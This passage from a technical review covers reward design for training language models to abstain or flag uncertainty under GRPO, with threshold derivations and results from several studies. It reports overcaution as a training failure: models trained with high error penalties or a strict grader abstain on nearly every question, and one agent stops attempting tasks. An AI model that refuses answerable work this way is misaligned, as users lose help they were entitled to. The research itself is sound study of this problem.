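The first two premises follow from the formula for the advantage. For the third, in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with 16 responses to each. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end. The share depends on how hard the questions are for the model, but such groups are clearly not rare. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with more all-wrong problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because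 a worse model will have more all-wrong problems whether or not they hold back its learning.

Now take a single group. One of Guo and colleagues' test questions asks when Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital, and the stored answer is 1534. Suppose that a model gives eight wrong dates and flags three of them as uncertain. Under a binary reward all eight responses earn 0, every advantage is 0, and nothing is learned. Under Guo and colleagues' values, a flagged error earns 0 and a silent error earns −2. The mean is −1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.97, so the advantages are:

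- flagged errors: (0 + 1.25) / 0.97 ≈ +1.29
- silent errors: (−2 + 1.25) / 0.97 ≈ −0.77

The update makes the three flagged responses more probable and the five silent ones less so. (Any two values in the same order would give the same advantages here, because of the division by the standard deviation.)

The reverse happens when the model knows the answer. If all eight responses are correct and three carry the marker, a binary reward again gives no signal. The graded reward gives 5 for a plain correct answer and 3.5 for a flagged one, so the flagged responses get −1.29 and the plain ones +0.77. Over many questions, the two kinds of group together train the model to use the marker more on questions it fails and less on those it can answer.

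The three-level reward provides less learning signal when a group has no correct answers. It gives every error the same value, so eight errors still produce eight advantages of zero. Such a group produces a signal only if it includes at least one abstention. With seven errors at −1 and one abstention at 0, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 and each error has an advantage of −0.38.

Guo and colleagues' experiment supplies the values but does not test this mechanism. They sampled one response per question and compared rewards across the batch. Each batch had 256 questions and the model answered around 30% correctly, so a batch with no correct answers would practically never occur.

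### What the extra signal teaches

The argument shows that the update is no longer zero, but not that it helps the model find the right answer. None of the eight responses about Spanish Town contains the date 1534, and the rewards don't favour dates closer to it. The difference between +1.29 and −0.77 depends entirely on the marker, so the model learns from this group to include the marker.

The model may also learn the wrong date, because the positive advantage of a flagged response applies to the date as well as the marker. If the flagged responses happened to say 1692 and the silent ones 1704, the update would also favour 1692. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to graded rewards under GRPO for this reason. They trained a model with four reward values to judge which of two solutions was correct, and in one early batch 18% of the responses were wrong but had positive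 advantages. Their remedy is to keep the comparison level at or above the minimum reward for a correct response. In the Spanish Town group, this would make all eight advantages negative while still penalising the flagged errors less than the silent ones. Whether a positive advantage for a wrong response is a defect depends on the aim. Garg and colleagues see it as reinforcing failure, but a designer who wants flagged errors to replace silent ones needs training to encourage that change to some extent.

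If the aim is to solve more problems, there are other ways to use all-wrong groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) keeps the binary reward but replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so a correct response always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. When all eight responses are wrong, the update lowers the probability of wrong responses. Probabilities sum to 1, so on average this raises the chance of a correct one. Feng and colleagues instead give larger penalties to wrong answers that the model assigned higher probability, which pushes it to try less likely answers. They report better results than standard GRPO on the MATH benchmark for two models, mostly on the harder problems.

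The second premise therefore holds because GRPO compares rewards with the group mean, so binary rewards need not waste these groups. The main difference is that the two alternatives use the otherwise wasted responses to teach the model to find correct answers, whereas behaviour categories use them to teach it to admit failure. *UCPO* (2026), which adjusts the reward for expressing uncertainty as training proceeds, supports this reading. It attributes its gains mainly to better-calibrated uncertainty and more reliable answers rather than to stronger reasoning.

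### When the model never flags

The signal also depends on the group containing both flagged and unflagged answers. If none of the eight wrong answers has a flag, all eight earn −2 and every advantage is zero again, so a reward value has no effect if the model never tries the behaviour it applies to. The advantages are also zero if all eight answers have a flag, because they all earn 0.

Guo and colleagues give a formal version of this limit. In their simplified account of one training step, the new probability of a response z is proportional to its old probability times exp(ηr(z)), where r(z) is its reward and η is the step size. The step can multiply the odds of a flagged error against a silent one by exp(2η), but a response that had zero probability keeps it. In practice a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and the limit comes from sampling. If a model flags 39%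 of its errors, 98% of all-wrong groups of eight will contain at least one flag. If it flags 0.5%, only about 4% will. (Both figures assume the same rate on every question.)

Guo and colleagues started at the favourable end of this range. Their prompt described the marker, and the untrained Llama model already flagged 39.3% of its errors on held-out questions. Before applying GRPO, they also used supervised training to make the model imitate responses that included an assessment of their own reliability. Abstain-R1's imitation stage served a similar purpose.

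A model that at first both attempts tasks and falls back safely can stop doing one of them. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. They prove that as the probability p of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. The intermediate reward therefore provides a signal only while the model still varies its behaviour, and a policy that nearly always falls back gets almost no push to try again. They showed this with a small agent that could either solve a maze or walk to an easily reached safe square. With c at 0.3 or higher, the agent soon stopped solving mazes, and with c at 0.1 it stopped going to the safe square.

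### Hindsight Refusal Augmentation

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, deal with missing refusals by writing them into the training data. Their main task is Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The reward has Wei and colleagues' three values, with a refusal in place of an abstention. Whenever the model gets a problem wrong, the procedure makes a second copy of the response:

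1. It keeps the reasoning up to the final answer and discards the answer.
2. It inserts a sentence of refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem."
3. It has the model add a short summary of what it tried.
4. It gives the copy a reward of 0 and adds it to the batch beside the original.

Guan and colleagues call this Hindsight Refusal Augmentation, and their whole method CaRL. The copy has the same reasoning as the failed response, so the two differ in whether they answer or refuse.

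In an all-wrong group of eight, the procedure adds eight refusals. The mean reward is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each error −1. When the model itself writes no refusals, the added ones have a positive advantage only on problems that it gets wrong more often than right, which works against it learning to refuse everything. For example, if six of the eight responses are correct and two are wrong, the procedure adds two refusals. The mean reward is then 0.4, and each refusal has an advantage of −0.5.

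Guan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 3,000 problems at three difficulty levels. The table gives percentages on 300 test problems, with errors calculated as the remainder. "Graded reward alone" uses the same three values without the added copies.

| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 59.7 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary reward | 64.1 | 0.3 | 35.6 |
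| Qwen3-8B, graded reward alone | 62.7 | 0.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with added refusals | 61.0 | 37.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 63.3 | 7.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, binary reward | 56.4 | 2.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, graded reward alone | 68.2 | 24.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, with added refusals | 67.3 | 32.5 | 0.3 |

For the smaller model, the graded reward alone gave almost the same results as the binary one. Raising the reward for a refusal from 0 to 0.5 made no real difference either, with refusals at 0.6%. This is what one would expect if the model almost never produced a refusal to reward. Adding the copies nearly eliminated wrong answers, but accuracy was about three points lower than with the binary reward. The larger model learned to refuse from the graded reward alone, though less thoroughly.

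The scarcity of refusals may not be the complete explanation. Guan and colleagues write that untrained models never refuse, yet in their main results the untrained 8B model refused 13.9% of the time. Training with the graded reward removed most of those refusals. The model may have learned not to refuse on easy problems, where a refusal scores below the group's average, and then applied this to hard ones, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

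The behaviour transferred to tasks outside the training data, with some loss of accuracy. On Sudoku puzzles, the 8B model's refusals rose from 10.6% to 36.6% while its accuracy hardly changed (46.9% against 46.3%). The 14B model's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 44.9%. On GPQA, the 8B model lost 1.5 points of accuracy, but its wrong answers fell from about 40% to 23%.

The added refusals are not the model's own samples, so part of the method resembles imitation. But imitation alone did much worse. Guan and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on a fixed collection of correct solutions and valid refusals. This worked reasonably well on Countdown, but on Sudoku the result was refusals on more than 90% of the puzzles and no correct solutions.

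## How the gaps between values decide when a model expresses doubt

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the size of the gaps between the reward values, which a ranking of behaviours does not specify. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidance for its own models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 99% sure fits this ranking, and so does one that abstains only when it is less than 1% sure.

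### The break-even confidence for abstaining

Take the three-level reward with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, and let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. The average reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is better when p is above λ/(1 + λ) and abstaining is better when p is below it. This break-even confidence is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.75 when λ is 3 and 0.9 when λ is 9. For example, if a model gets a certain type of question right 70% of the time, answering earns 0.4 on average with λ = 1, so the model should answer. With λ = 3, answering earns −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain, even though a correct answer still earns the most and a wrong answer the least.

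The same rule appears in Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, as the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct decision, the system should classify only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. Setting c to 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above, so λ = 4 corresponds to c = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the system does not need to know its exact probability of being right. With a threshold of 0.8, it should classify whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A model that only has to choose between answering and abstaining therefore has less to learn than one that must state an accurate confidence.

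Kalai and colleagues show that penalising errors by L has the same effect as scoring errors 0 and giving a credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. In any scheme with three reward levels, the break-even confidence is the abstention reward's distance above the error reward, as a fraction of the distance from the error reward to the correct-answer reward. The values that Jha and colleagues tried give break-even confidences from 0.025 to 0.65, and those of Godin and colleagues give 0.01. These figures apply to a policy that maximises its average reward, and a trained model may not match them.

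### The break-even confidence for flagging

A flagged answer differs from an abstention because its reward still depends on whether it is right. Let A and B be the rewards for a plain answer that is right or wrong, and a and b the rewards for a flagged one. A plain answer earns pA + (1 − p)B on average and a flagged one earns pa + (1 − p)b. The plain answer is better when

p(A − a) > (1 − p)(b − B)

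which gives a break-even confidence of

(b − B) / ((A − a) + (b − B))

Here A − a is the reward lost by flagging a right answer, and b − B is the reward gained by flagging a wrong one. The formula assumes that both are positive. If a flagged answer gets a reward of 0 whether or not it is right, flagging is equivalent to abstaining, and with A = 1 and B = −λ the formula reduces to λ/(1 + λ).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general threshold for choosing between two actions and noted that its four values have only one degree of freedom for the decision. Many different sets of values therefore give the same threshold. For example, adding 100 to the reward for every right answer, flagged or not, would leave the break-even confidence unchanged. It would strengthen the incentive to be right without strengthening the incentive to flag or to stay silent.

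Guo and colleagues tried two sets of rewards for their uncertainty marker. The early set gave 5 for an unflagged correct answer, 1 for a flagged correct answer, 0 for a flagged error and −1 for an unflagged error. Flagging therefore lowered the reward for a correct answer by 4 and raised the reward for an error by 1, so the break-even confidence was 1/(4 + 1) = 0.20. The final set raised the reward for a flagged correct answer to 3.5 and lowered the reward for an unflagged error to −2. Flagging then lowered the reward for a correct answer by 1.5 and raised the reward for an error by 2, so the break-even confidence rose to 2/(1.5 + 2) = 0.57. The first change alone would have raised it to 0.40, and the second alone to 0.33.

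Under the early values, a model should flag an answer only if it is much more likely to be wrong than right. Under the final values, it should also flag answers that are slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### The marker study

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 11,000 trivia-style factual prompts. After imitation training, they ran about 215 steps of GRPO with a weak KL anchor. They compared the trained model with the original on six sets of factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. The table gives percentages of all responses, with silent errors calculated as the remainder.

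| Outcome | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.7 | 28.5 |
| Correct and flagged | 0.6 | 10.2 |
| Wrong and flagged | 38.0 | 58.7 |
| Wrong and silent | 44.4 | 12.8 |
| Contains an answer line | 58.9 | 99.9 |

Silent errors fell sharply after training. The model flagged about 82% of its errors, up from 46%, but it also flagged 36% of its correct answers, up from 3%. (Guo and colleagues describe the figures of 38.0% and 58.7% as shares of wrong answers, but they add up to the overall flagging rate only as shares of all responses.) The trained model also flagged more responses on harder questions, roughly as expected from a threshold. It flagged 94.6% of its responses on MuSiQue, where it got 6.6% of the questions right, and 44.2% on TriviaQA, where it got 56.0% right.

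Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from learning the response format. The original model omitted the final answer line, the only part that the program checks for correctness, in about 41% of its responses. Among responses that included the line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after it. The original model may have omitted the line mostly on hard questions, in which case the 30% overstates how well it would have done on the full set.

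The marker can also trigger a document search. In a separate test, a small classifier used the trained model's internal state to decide when to search. The model searched on 61% of questions and answered 40.9% exactly right. The original model answered 25.9% correctly without searching and 28.4% when it searched every time. The combined system scored higher, but these figures do not separate the benefit of well-placed searches from the other effects of training.

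### Changing the gaps while keeping the order

Guo and colleagues compared the two sets of values on 1,100 held-out questions. The last column below is the difference between two figures they report.

| Reward values | Break-even confidence | Accuracy | All answers flagged | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 29.7% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 8% |
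| 5, 1, 0, −1 | 0.20 | 48.7% | 40.0% | 61.2% | 16% |
| 5, 3.5, 0, −2, with a repetition penalty | 0.57 | 46.6% | 57.5% | 76.0% | 36% |

The model used the marker more under the values with the higher break-even confidence, as the formula predicts. If a model moves from a threshold of 0.20 to one of 0.57, the answers that change from plain to flagged should be right between 20% and 57% of the time. Flagged errors rose by about 9 percentage points of all responses and flagged correct answers by 8 or 9, so the additional flagged answers were right nearly half the time, which is within the expected range. However, this is a net comparison of two separately trained models.

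The average rewards also show that the early values did little to encourage flagging. At 48.7% accuracy, a model that never flagged would have earned about 1.9 per question under those values, roughly the same as the trained model. The reward the trained model gained by flagging wrong answers was roughly equal to the reward it lost by flagging right ones. The prompt and the imitation stage may therefore explain much of the flagging in that version. Under the final values, the trained model earned about 1.8 (ignoring the repetition penalty), against 1.6 for flagging everything and 1.3 for flagging nothing at the same accuracy. Selective flagging now earned more, though only slightly more than flagging everything.

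The repetition penalty complicates the comparison because Guo and colleagues introduced it together with the final values. It subtracts 0.5 for each additional marker once a response has more than two, up to a total of 2. If the count starts at the third marker, a response with three markers has a break-even confidence of 0.43 instead of 0.57, and one with six or more never earns more than a plain answer. The penalty lowers the reward for heavy flagging, so it probably didn't cause the rise in the share of flagged responses. It could still have affected accuracy or where the model placed its markers.

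Each result comes from a single training run. Guo and colleagues say that they saw no systematic variation when they restarted runs, but they did not measure it formally. Elsewhere they report results for what appears to be the same recipe on the same number of held-out questions, where the model was 47.1% accurate and flagged 72.9% of its errors and about 40% of its correct answers. Differences of three to five points can therefore arise without any change in the values. The rises of 15 points in flagged errors and 20 points in flagged correct answers are much larger than that, but the two-point fall in accuracy is smaller, so it is weak evidence that flagging more makes a model answer less accurately.

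Because Guo and colleagues sampled only one response per question, the results may not carry over to ordinary GRPO.

A break-even confidence also affects only doubts that the model can detect. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the trained model answered "golf" without a marker; the correct answer is water polo. When asked when England last won the World Cup, it correctly answered 1966 but added a marker and a confused remark about the wording. A larger penalty for unmarked errors would make the model flag more of the answers it detects as doubtful, but would not by itself help it detect that "golf" was doubtful.

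### A category that is never worth choosing

When a model has more than two behaviours to choose from, poorly chosen gaps can make one of them pointless. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, a flagged answer earns 0.6 if right and −0.4 if wrong, and an abstention earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average rewards are 2p − 1 for a plain answer, p − 0.4 for a flagged one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining therefore earns the most when p is below 0.4, flagging when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and answering plainly when it is above 0.6, so these gaps make all three behaviours useful.

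Now suppose the flagged answer earns 0.3 if right and −0.5 if wrong. The order of the five values is unchanged, but the average reward for flagging becomes 0.8p − 0.5. The table compares the two versions.

| Probability of being right | Plain answer | Abstention | Flagged, 0.6 and −0.4 | Flagged, 0.3 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.26 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.14 |
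| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

In the second version, a flagged answer earns more on average than an abstention only when the model's confidence is above 0.625, but a plain answer earns more than a flagged one whenever confidence is above 0.417. At every level of confidence, either abstaining or answering plainly earns more than flagging, so a model that maximised its average reward would never flag, however carefully the designer had ranked the five outcomes.

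With these values for plain answers and abstentions, a flagged answer is ever worth choosing only if a + b is positive. A plain answer and an abstention earn the same when p is 0.5, and flagging compares best with the better of the two at that point, where it earns (a + b)/2. The sum a + b is 0.2 in the first version and −0.2 in the second.

Comparing the categories in pairs would not reveal the problem. By Elkan's criterion, the best policy never chooses an option if another does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be. Neither alternative rules out the flagged answer in the second version, since it earns more than a plain answer when wrong and more than an abstention when right. But a model that tossed a coin between answering plainly and abstaining would average 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, which beats the flagged answer in one case and equals it in the other.

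Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, found a similar condition for systems that sort inputs into two classes. Chow had assumed that an error has a larger penalty than a rejection, and a rejection a larger penalty than a correct decision. Hu shows that rejecting is worthwhile only under a stricter inequality. If both kinds of error have a penalty of 1, the penalty for a rejection must be less than one half. The best guess between two classes is right at least half the time, so its expected penalty is at most one half. A rejection with a penalty of 0.7 is therefore pointless, even though an error has a larger penalty.

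The confidence-based marking used in examinations (1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer, and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one) avoids this difficulty because each confidence level gives the highest expected mark over some range of p. Low confidence is best when p is below 0.67, middle confidence between 0.67 and 0.80, and high confidence above 0.80.

Even when a category is the best choice over some range of p, the incentive to use it may be small. In the first version of the example, flagging gains at most 0.1 over the better alternative, at p = 0.5. Values of 0.8 and −0.2 would raise this to 0.3, but they would also widen the range for flagging to between 0.2 and 0.8. If the values for plain answers and abstentions are fixed as they are here, a designer cannot strengthen the incentive to flag without also making flagging the best choice over a wider range.

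### One threshold for every user

The threshold implied by the gaps reflects a judgement about how bad an error is compared with a missing answer, and that judgement depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study. Scores of +1 and −1 nevertheless set the threshold at 50% for every use.

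If a wrong answer does a doctor nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.9. For a quiz player who loses nothing by guessing, that threshold is 0. A model trained with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer has a threshold of 0.5, which serves both users badly. When it has a 70% chance of being right, its training reward favours answering, but the answer is worth 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 to the doctor. When it has a 30% chance, the reward favours abstaining, and the player loses an expected 0.3 points. Better knowledge of its own accuracy would not help the model here, because the two users want different behaviour at the same level of confidence.

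The right threshold can change from one case to the next, even for a single user. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank approves or refuses card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. By the general formula, the bank should approve a $10 payment if the chance that it is legitimate is above about 60%, but a $1,000 payment only if the chance is above about 96%.

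*TIAR* instead objects that a fixed threshold treats all questions as equally difficult. This objection seems mistaken, because a harder question has a lower p, so a model with a fixed threshold already abstains more on hard questions. The paper's varying abstention value amounts to 1 − 2p, but since a plain answer earns 2p − 1, abstaining is still the better choice only below p = 0.5. The change doubles the difference in reward between abstaining and answering at every level of confidence, which may help training. Adapting the threshold to anyone's needs would require an abstention value that depends on the stakes instead of the difficulty.

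One remedy is to train a separate model for each error penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues did. Another is to state the penalty in the prompt and have one model adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues recommend the second approach for evaluations, so that a model can guess when the instructions permit it and abstain when they do not. When they tried this, GPT-5-mini, which had abstained on most of SimpleQA, became more accurate than o4-mini. Its earlier deficit was therefore due more to its threshold for answering than to a lack of knowledge. But newer models still guessed too much when the stated penalties were high, which suggests that prompting alone is not enough.

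### Training for a stated confidence target

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, used a method they call RLEC to train single models to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. For example, a prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is at least 0.8 confident, and otherwise to write "I am not sure." For a target t, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model has probability p of being correct, the average reward for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), so the break-even confidence is t.

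An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same reward and varied the target from question to question, but the model behaved almost identically at every target. Its developers attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once, and Mohamadi et al. had argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle every error penalty. He et al. instead trace the failure to two features of the training.

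GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a group contains only correct and wrong answers, the advantages are therefore the same whether an error earns −1, as with a target of 0.5, or −9, as with a target of 0.9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

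RLEC therefore subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, questions with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. The penalty is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. To limit this, He and colleagues multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 0.9, the reward for a right answer shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the reward for a wrong answer goes from −9 to −0.9. The break-even confidence stays the same, because the scaling multiplies every reward for a given target by the same positive number.

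They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. On eight benchmarks, as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, with Wei and colleagues' three-level reward or with the earlier method hardly changed. The larger model also kept its ability to answer. With a target of 0, it got 64.1% of all questions right, compared with 64.0% for a model trained with a binary reward.

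The target also controlled abstention quite finely. When He and colleagues raised it in steps of 0.01 on two years of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, abstention rose steadily, and wrong answers fell much faster than correct ones. This pattern continued up to 0.95, although training had only used targets up to 0.90.

Two of the ablations show that what a model learns depends on more than the break-even confidence. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model again ignored the target. When they kept b at 1 throughout, the model also failed to distinguish the targets during training, even though this leaves every break-even confidence unchanged. With b at 0, the model separated the targets early, but its behaviour fluctuated sharply. Values that imply the same best policy can therefore differ in how well a model learns it.

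Models trained with RLEC did not always reach the accuracy requested in the prompt. He et al. measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. For the larger model, the shortfall across all questions was only 0.001 with RLEC, compared with 0.045 after training with a binary reward. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions answered from memory, the shortfall was 0.368 with RLEC and 0.372 with the binary reward. A model that answered and was always wrong would have a shortfall of 0.45, so the target had almost no effect on accuracy there. RLEC reduced the penalty from errors on this benchmark by abstaining more, but abstaining on every question would have scored better still.

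He and colleagues attribute such errors to missing knowledge, but the training data may also have contributed. A model can often judge its answer to a mathematics problem by checking its reasoning, and its answer to a question about supplied paragraphs by checking whether they contain the evidence. Neither task gives it much practice in judging whether it remembers an isolated fact.

A model can also meet the requested accuracy overall without applying the threshold to each question. Suppose the target is 0.8 and a model answers 60 questions on which it has a 95% chance of being right and 20 on which it has a 50% chance. Its expected accuracy is about 84%, which meets the target, but it should have abstained on the 20 harder questions. For this reason, He and colleagues also report a score that deducts points for such answers, and on this score RLEC beat training with a binary reward on average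 at both model sizes. They trained each version only once, so small differences between the variants mean little, but the difference between a model that follows the target and one that ignores it is large.

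## Whether graded rewards produce better models

Break-even confidences predict what a model would do if it maximised its average reward. To find out what training achieves in practice, researchers have to train the same model on the same data under different rewards. In most such experiments, a graded reward removes a large share of the wrong answers and some of the correct ones. It is harder to tell whether the model has learned to recognise its errors or only to answer less often.

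### A three-level reward against a binary one

Wei and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. The three-level reward had its usual values of +1, 0 and −1. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, both from memory and with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets, with coverage and risk calculated from those averages.

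| Model and setting | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 99 | 71 |
| Qwen, from memory | three-level | 18.6 | 12.9 | 32 | 41 |
| Llama, from memory | binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100 | 63 |
| Llama, from memory | three-level | 31.0 | 20.5 | 52 | 40 |
| Qwen, with documents | binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 98 | 51 |
| Qwen, with documents | three-level | 37.6 | 14.6 | 52 | 28 |
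| Llama, with documents | binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 100 | 48 |
| Llama, with documents | three-level | 44.4 | 18.8 | 63 | 30 |

The three-level reward removed 29 to 58 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 6 to 10 correct ones, which is much better than withholding answers at random. The binary Llama model with documents got about half its answers right, so random withholding would have lost roughly one correct answer for each error avoided, while the three-level version lost about one for every four errors avoided.

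On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the three-level Llama model abstained on 84.5% of the questions and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the binary version got nearly all of them wrong. Some of the behaviour carried over to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the three-level model's error rate was 12.7%, against 16.3% for the untrained model. Larger models gained less. On CRAG, accuracy minus error rate rose by 32 points for the Llama model and by 11 for Qwen2.5-32B, which started from a much better score. The GSM8K and model-size comparisons use untrained models as the baseline, so they don't isolate the effect of the third reward level.

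Wei and colleagues also tried more elaborate rewards, but none scored higher than the plain three-level one. When Llama was given documents, accuracy minus error rate averaged 25.6 with the plain reward and 23.2 with a variant that gives abstentions the full +1 on questions the model had always failed. They attribute the lower score to the fixed labels. If the model learns to answer one of these questions, its correct answer still receives −1.

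Three other variants added a reward for reasoning, which a judge model graded as useful or not. On CRAG they scored 35.6 to 37.0, against 37.2 for the plain reward, differences too small to rank them confidently. Two of the formulas also have odd side effects. One multiplies the outcome reward by 1 plus the reasoning grade, so a wrong answer with useful reasoning earns −2 instead of −1. The other gives a correct answer with poor reasoning 0, the same as an abstention. Adding half the reasoning grade improved the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but lowered the main measure by about one point.

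The choice of grader mattered far more than any of these additions. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on nearly everything, answering 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly. The rule-based check compared answers literally, so it rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which probably made answering seem much riskier during training than it was.

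### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the error penalty λ when training models on logic puzzles. In these puzzles, each inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong when trained with a binary reward (λ = 0). With λ = 1, it got about 3% wrong, solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. Models trained with λ of 1, 2 or 5 abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. The model trained with λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle.

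Around step 80 of training, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. A model that had lost its ability to solve puzzles would not have recovered in this way.

The pattern was similar but weaker on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark, where the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 4,000 problems. The table gives results on 2,538 other problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

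| λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 is a very good tradeoff because it removes about five wrong answers per 100 problems and loses less than one correct answer. Over a quarter of the drop in wrong answers is due to formatting, since badly formatted responses count as wrong and the λ = 0 model produced more of them. Later increases lose more correct answers for each error they avoid. Going from 5 to 10 avoids 2.5 errors but loses 19 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error harms the user nearly eight times as much as a correct answer helps.

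Abstention was much less effective at separating right answers from wrong ones on medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance examinations, Qwen3-1.7B got 50.1% right with λ = 0. With λ = 1 it answered 54% of the questions and got 59.3% of those right. Coverage fell to 21% with λ = 2 and to 7% with λ = 5, where accuracy on the answered questions reached 87%. With λ = 10 the model abstained on more than 99%. Compared with λ = 0, the λ = 1 model gave 18 fewer correct answers and 28 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so about four in ten of the answers lost to abstention were correct, compared with about one in seven on MATH. The models and question formats differ, but the result fits He and colleagues' finding that a stated target had almost no effect on the accuracy of facts recalled from memory.

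Mohamadi and colleagues also scored every model under every error penalty λ, to see whether each did best under the one it was trained with. On MATH, this held for three of the five penalties, and a model trained with a neighbouring λ scored slightly higher under the other two. When errors counted ten times as much as correct answers, the λ = 10 model averaged 0.39 per problem and the λ = 0 model averaged −0.20.

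The models can also work in sequence. Each problem goes first to the λ = 10 model. If a model abstains, the problem passes to the model with the next lower penalty. On MATH, this sequence solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem, while a majority vote over 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model solved 91.1%.

A simpler procedure is to ask the same model again until it answers. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model reached 92.5% correct within 64 attempts and left only 0.5% unanswered, while majority voting raised the λ = 0 model only from 85% to 88%. Here a graded reward led to more correct answers, and the gain can't come from answering fewer questions because the model answered nearly all of them. On MATH, the same procedure with up to 16 attempts reached 90.3%, just below the majority vote, and its only advantage was again that it needed fewer attempts.

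### Changing the value of an abstention

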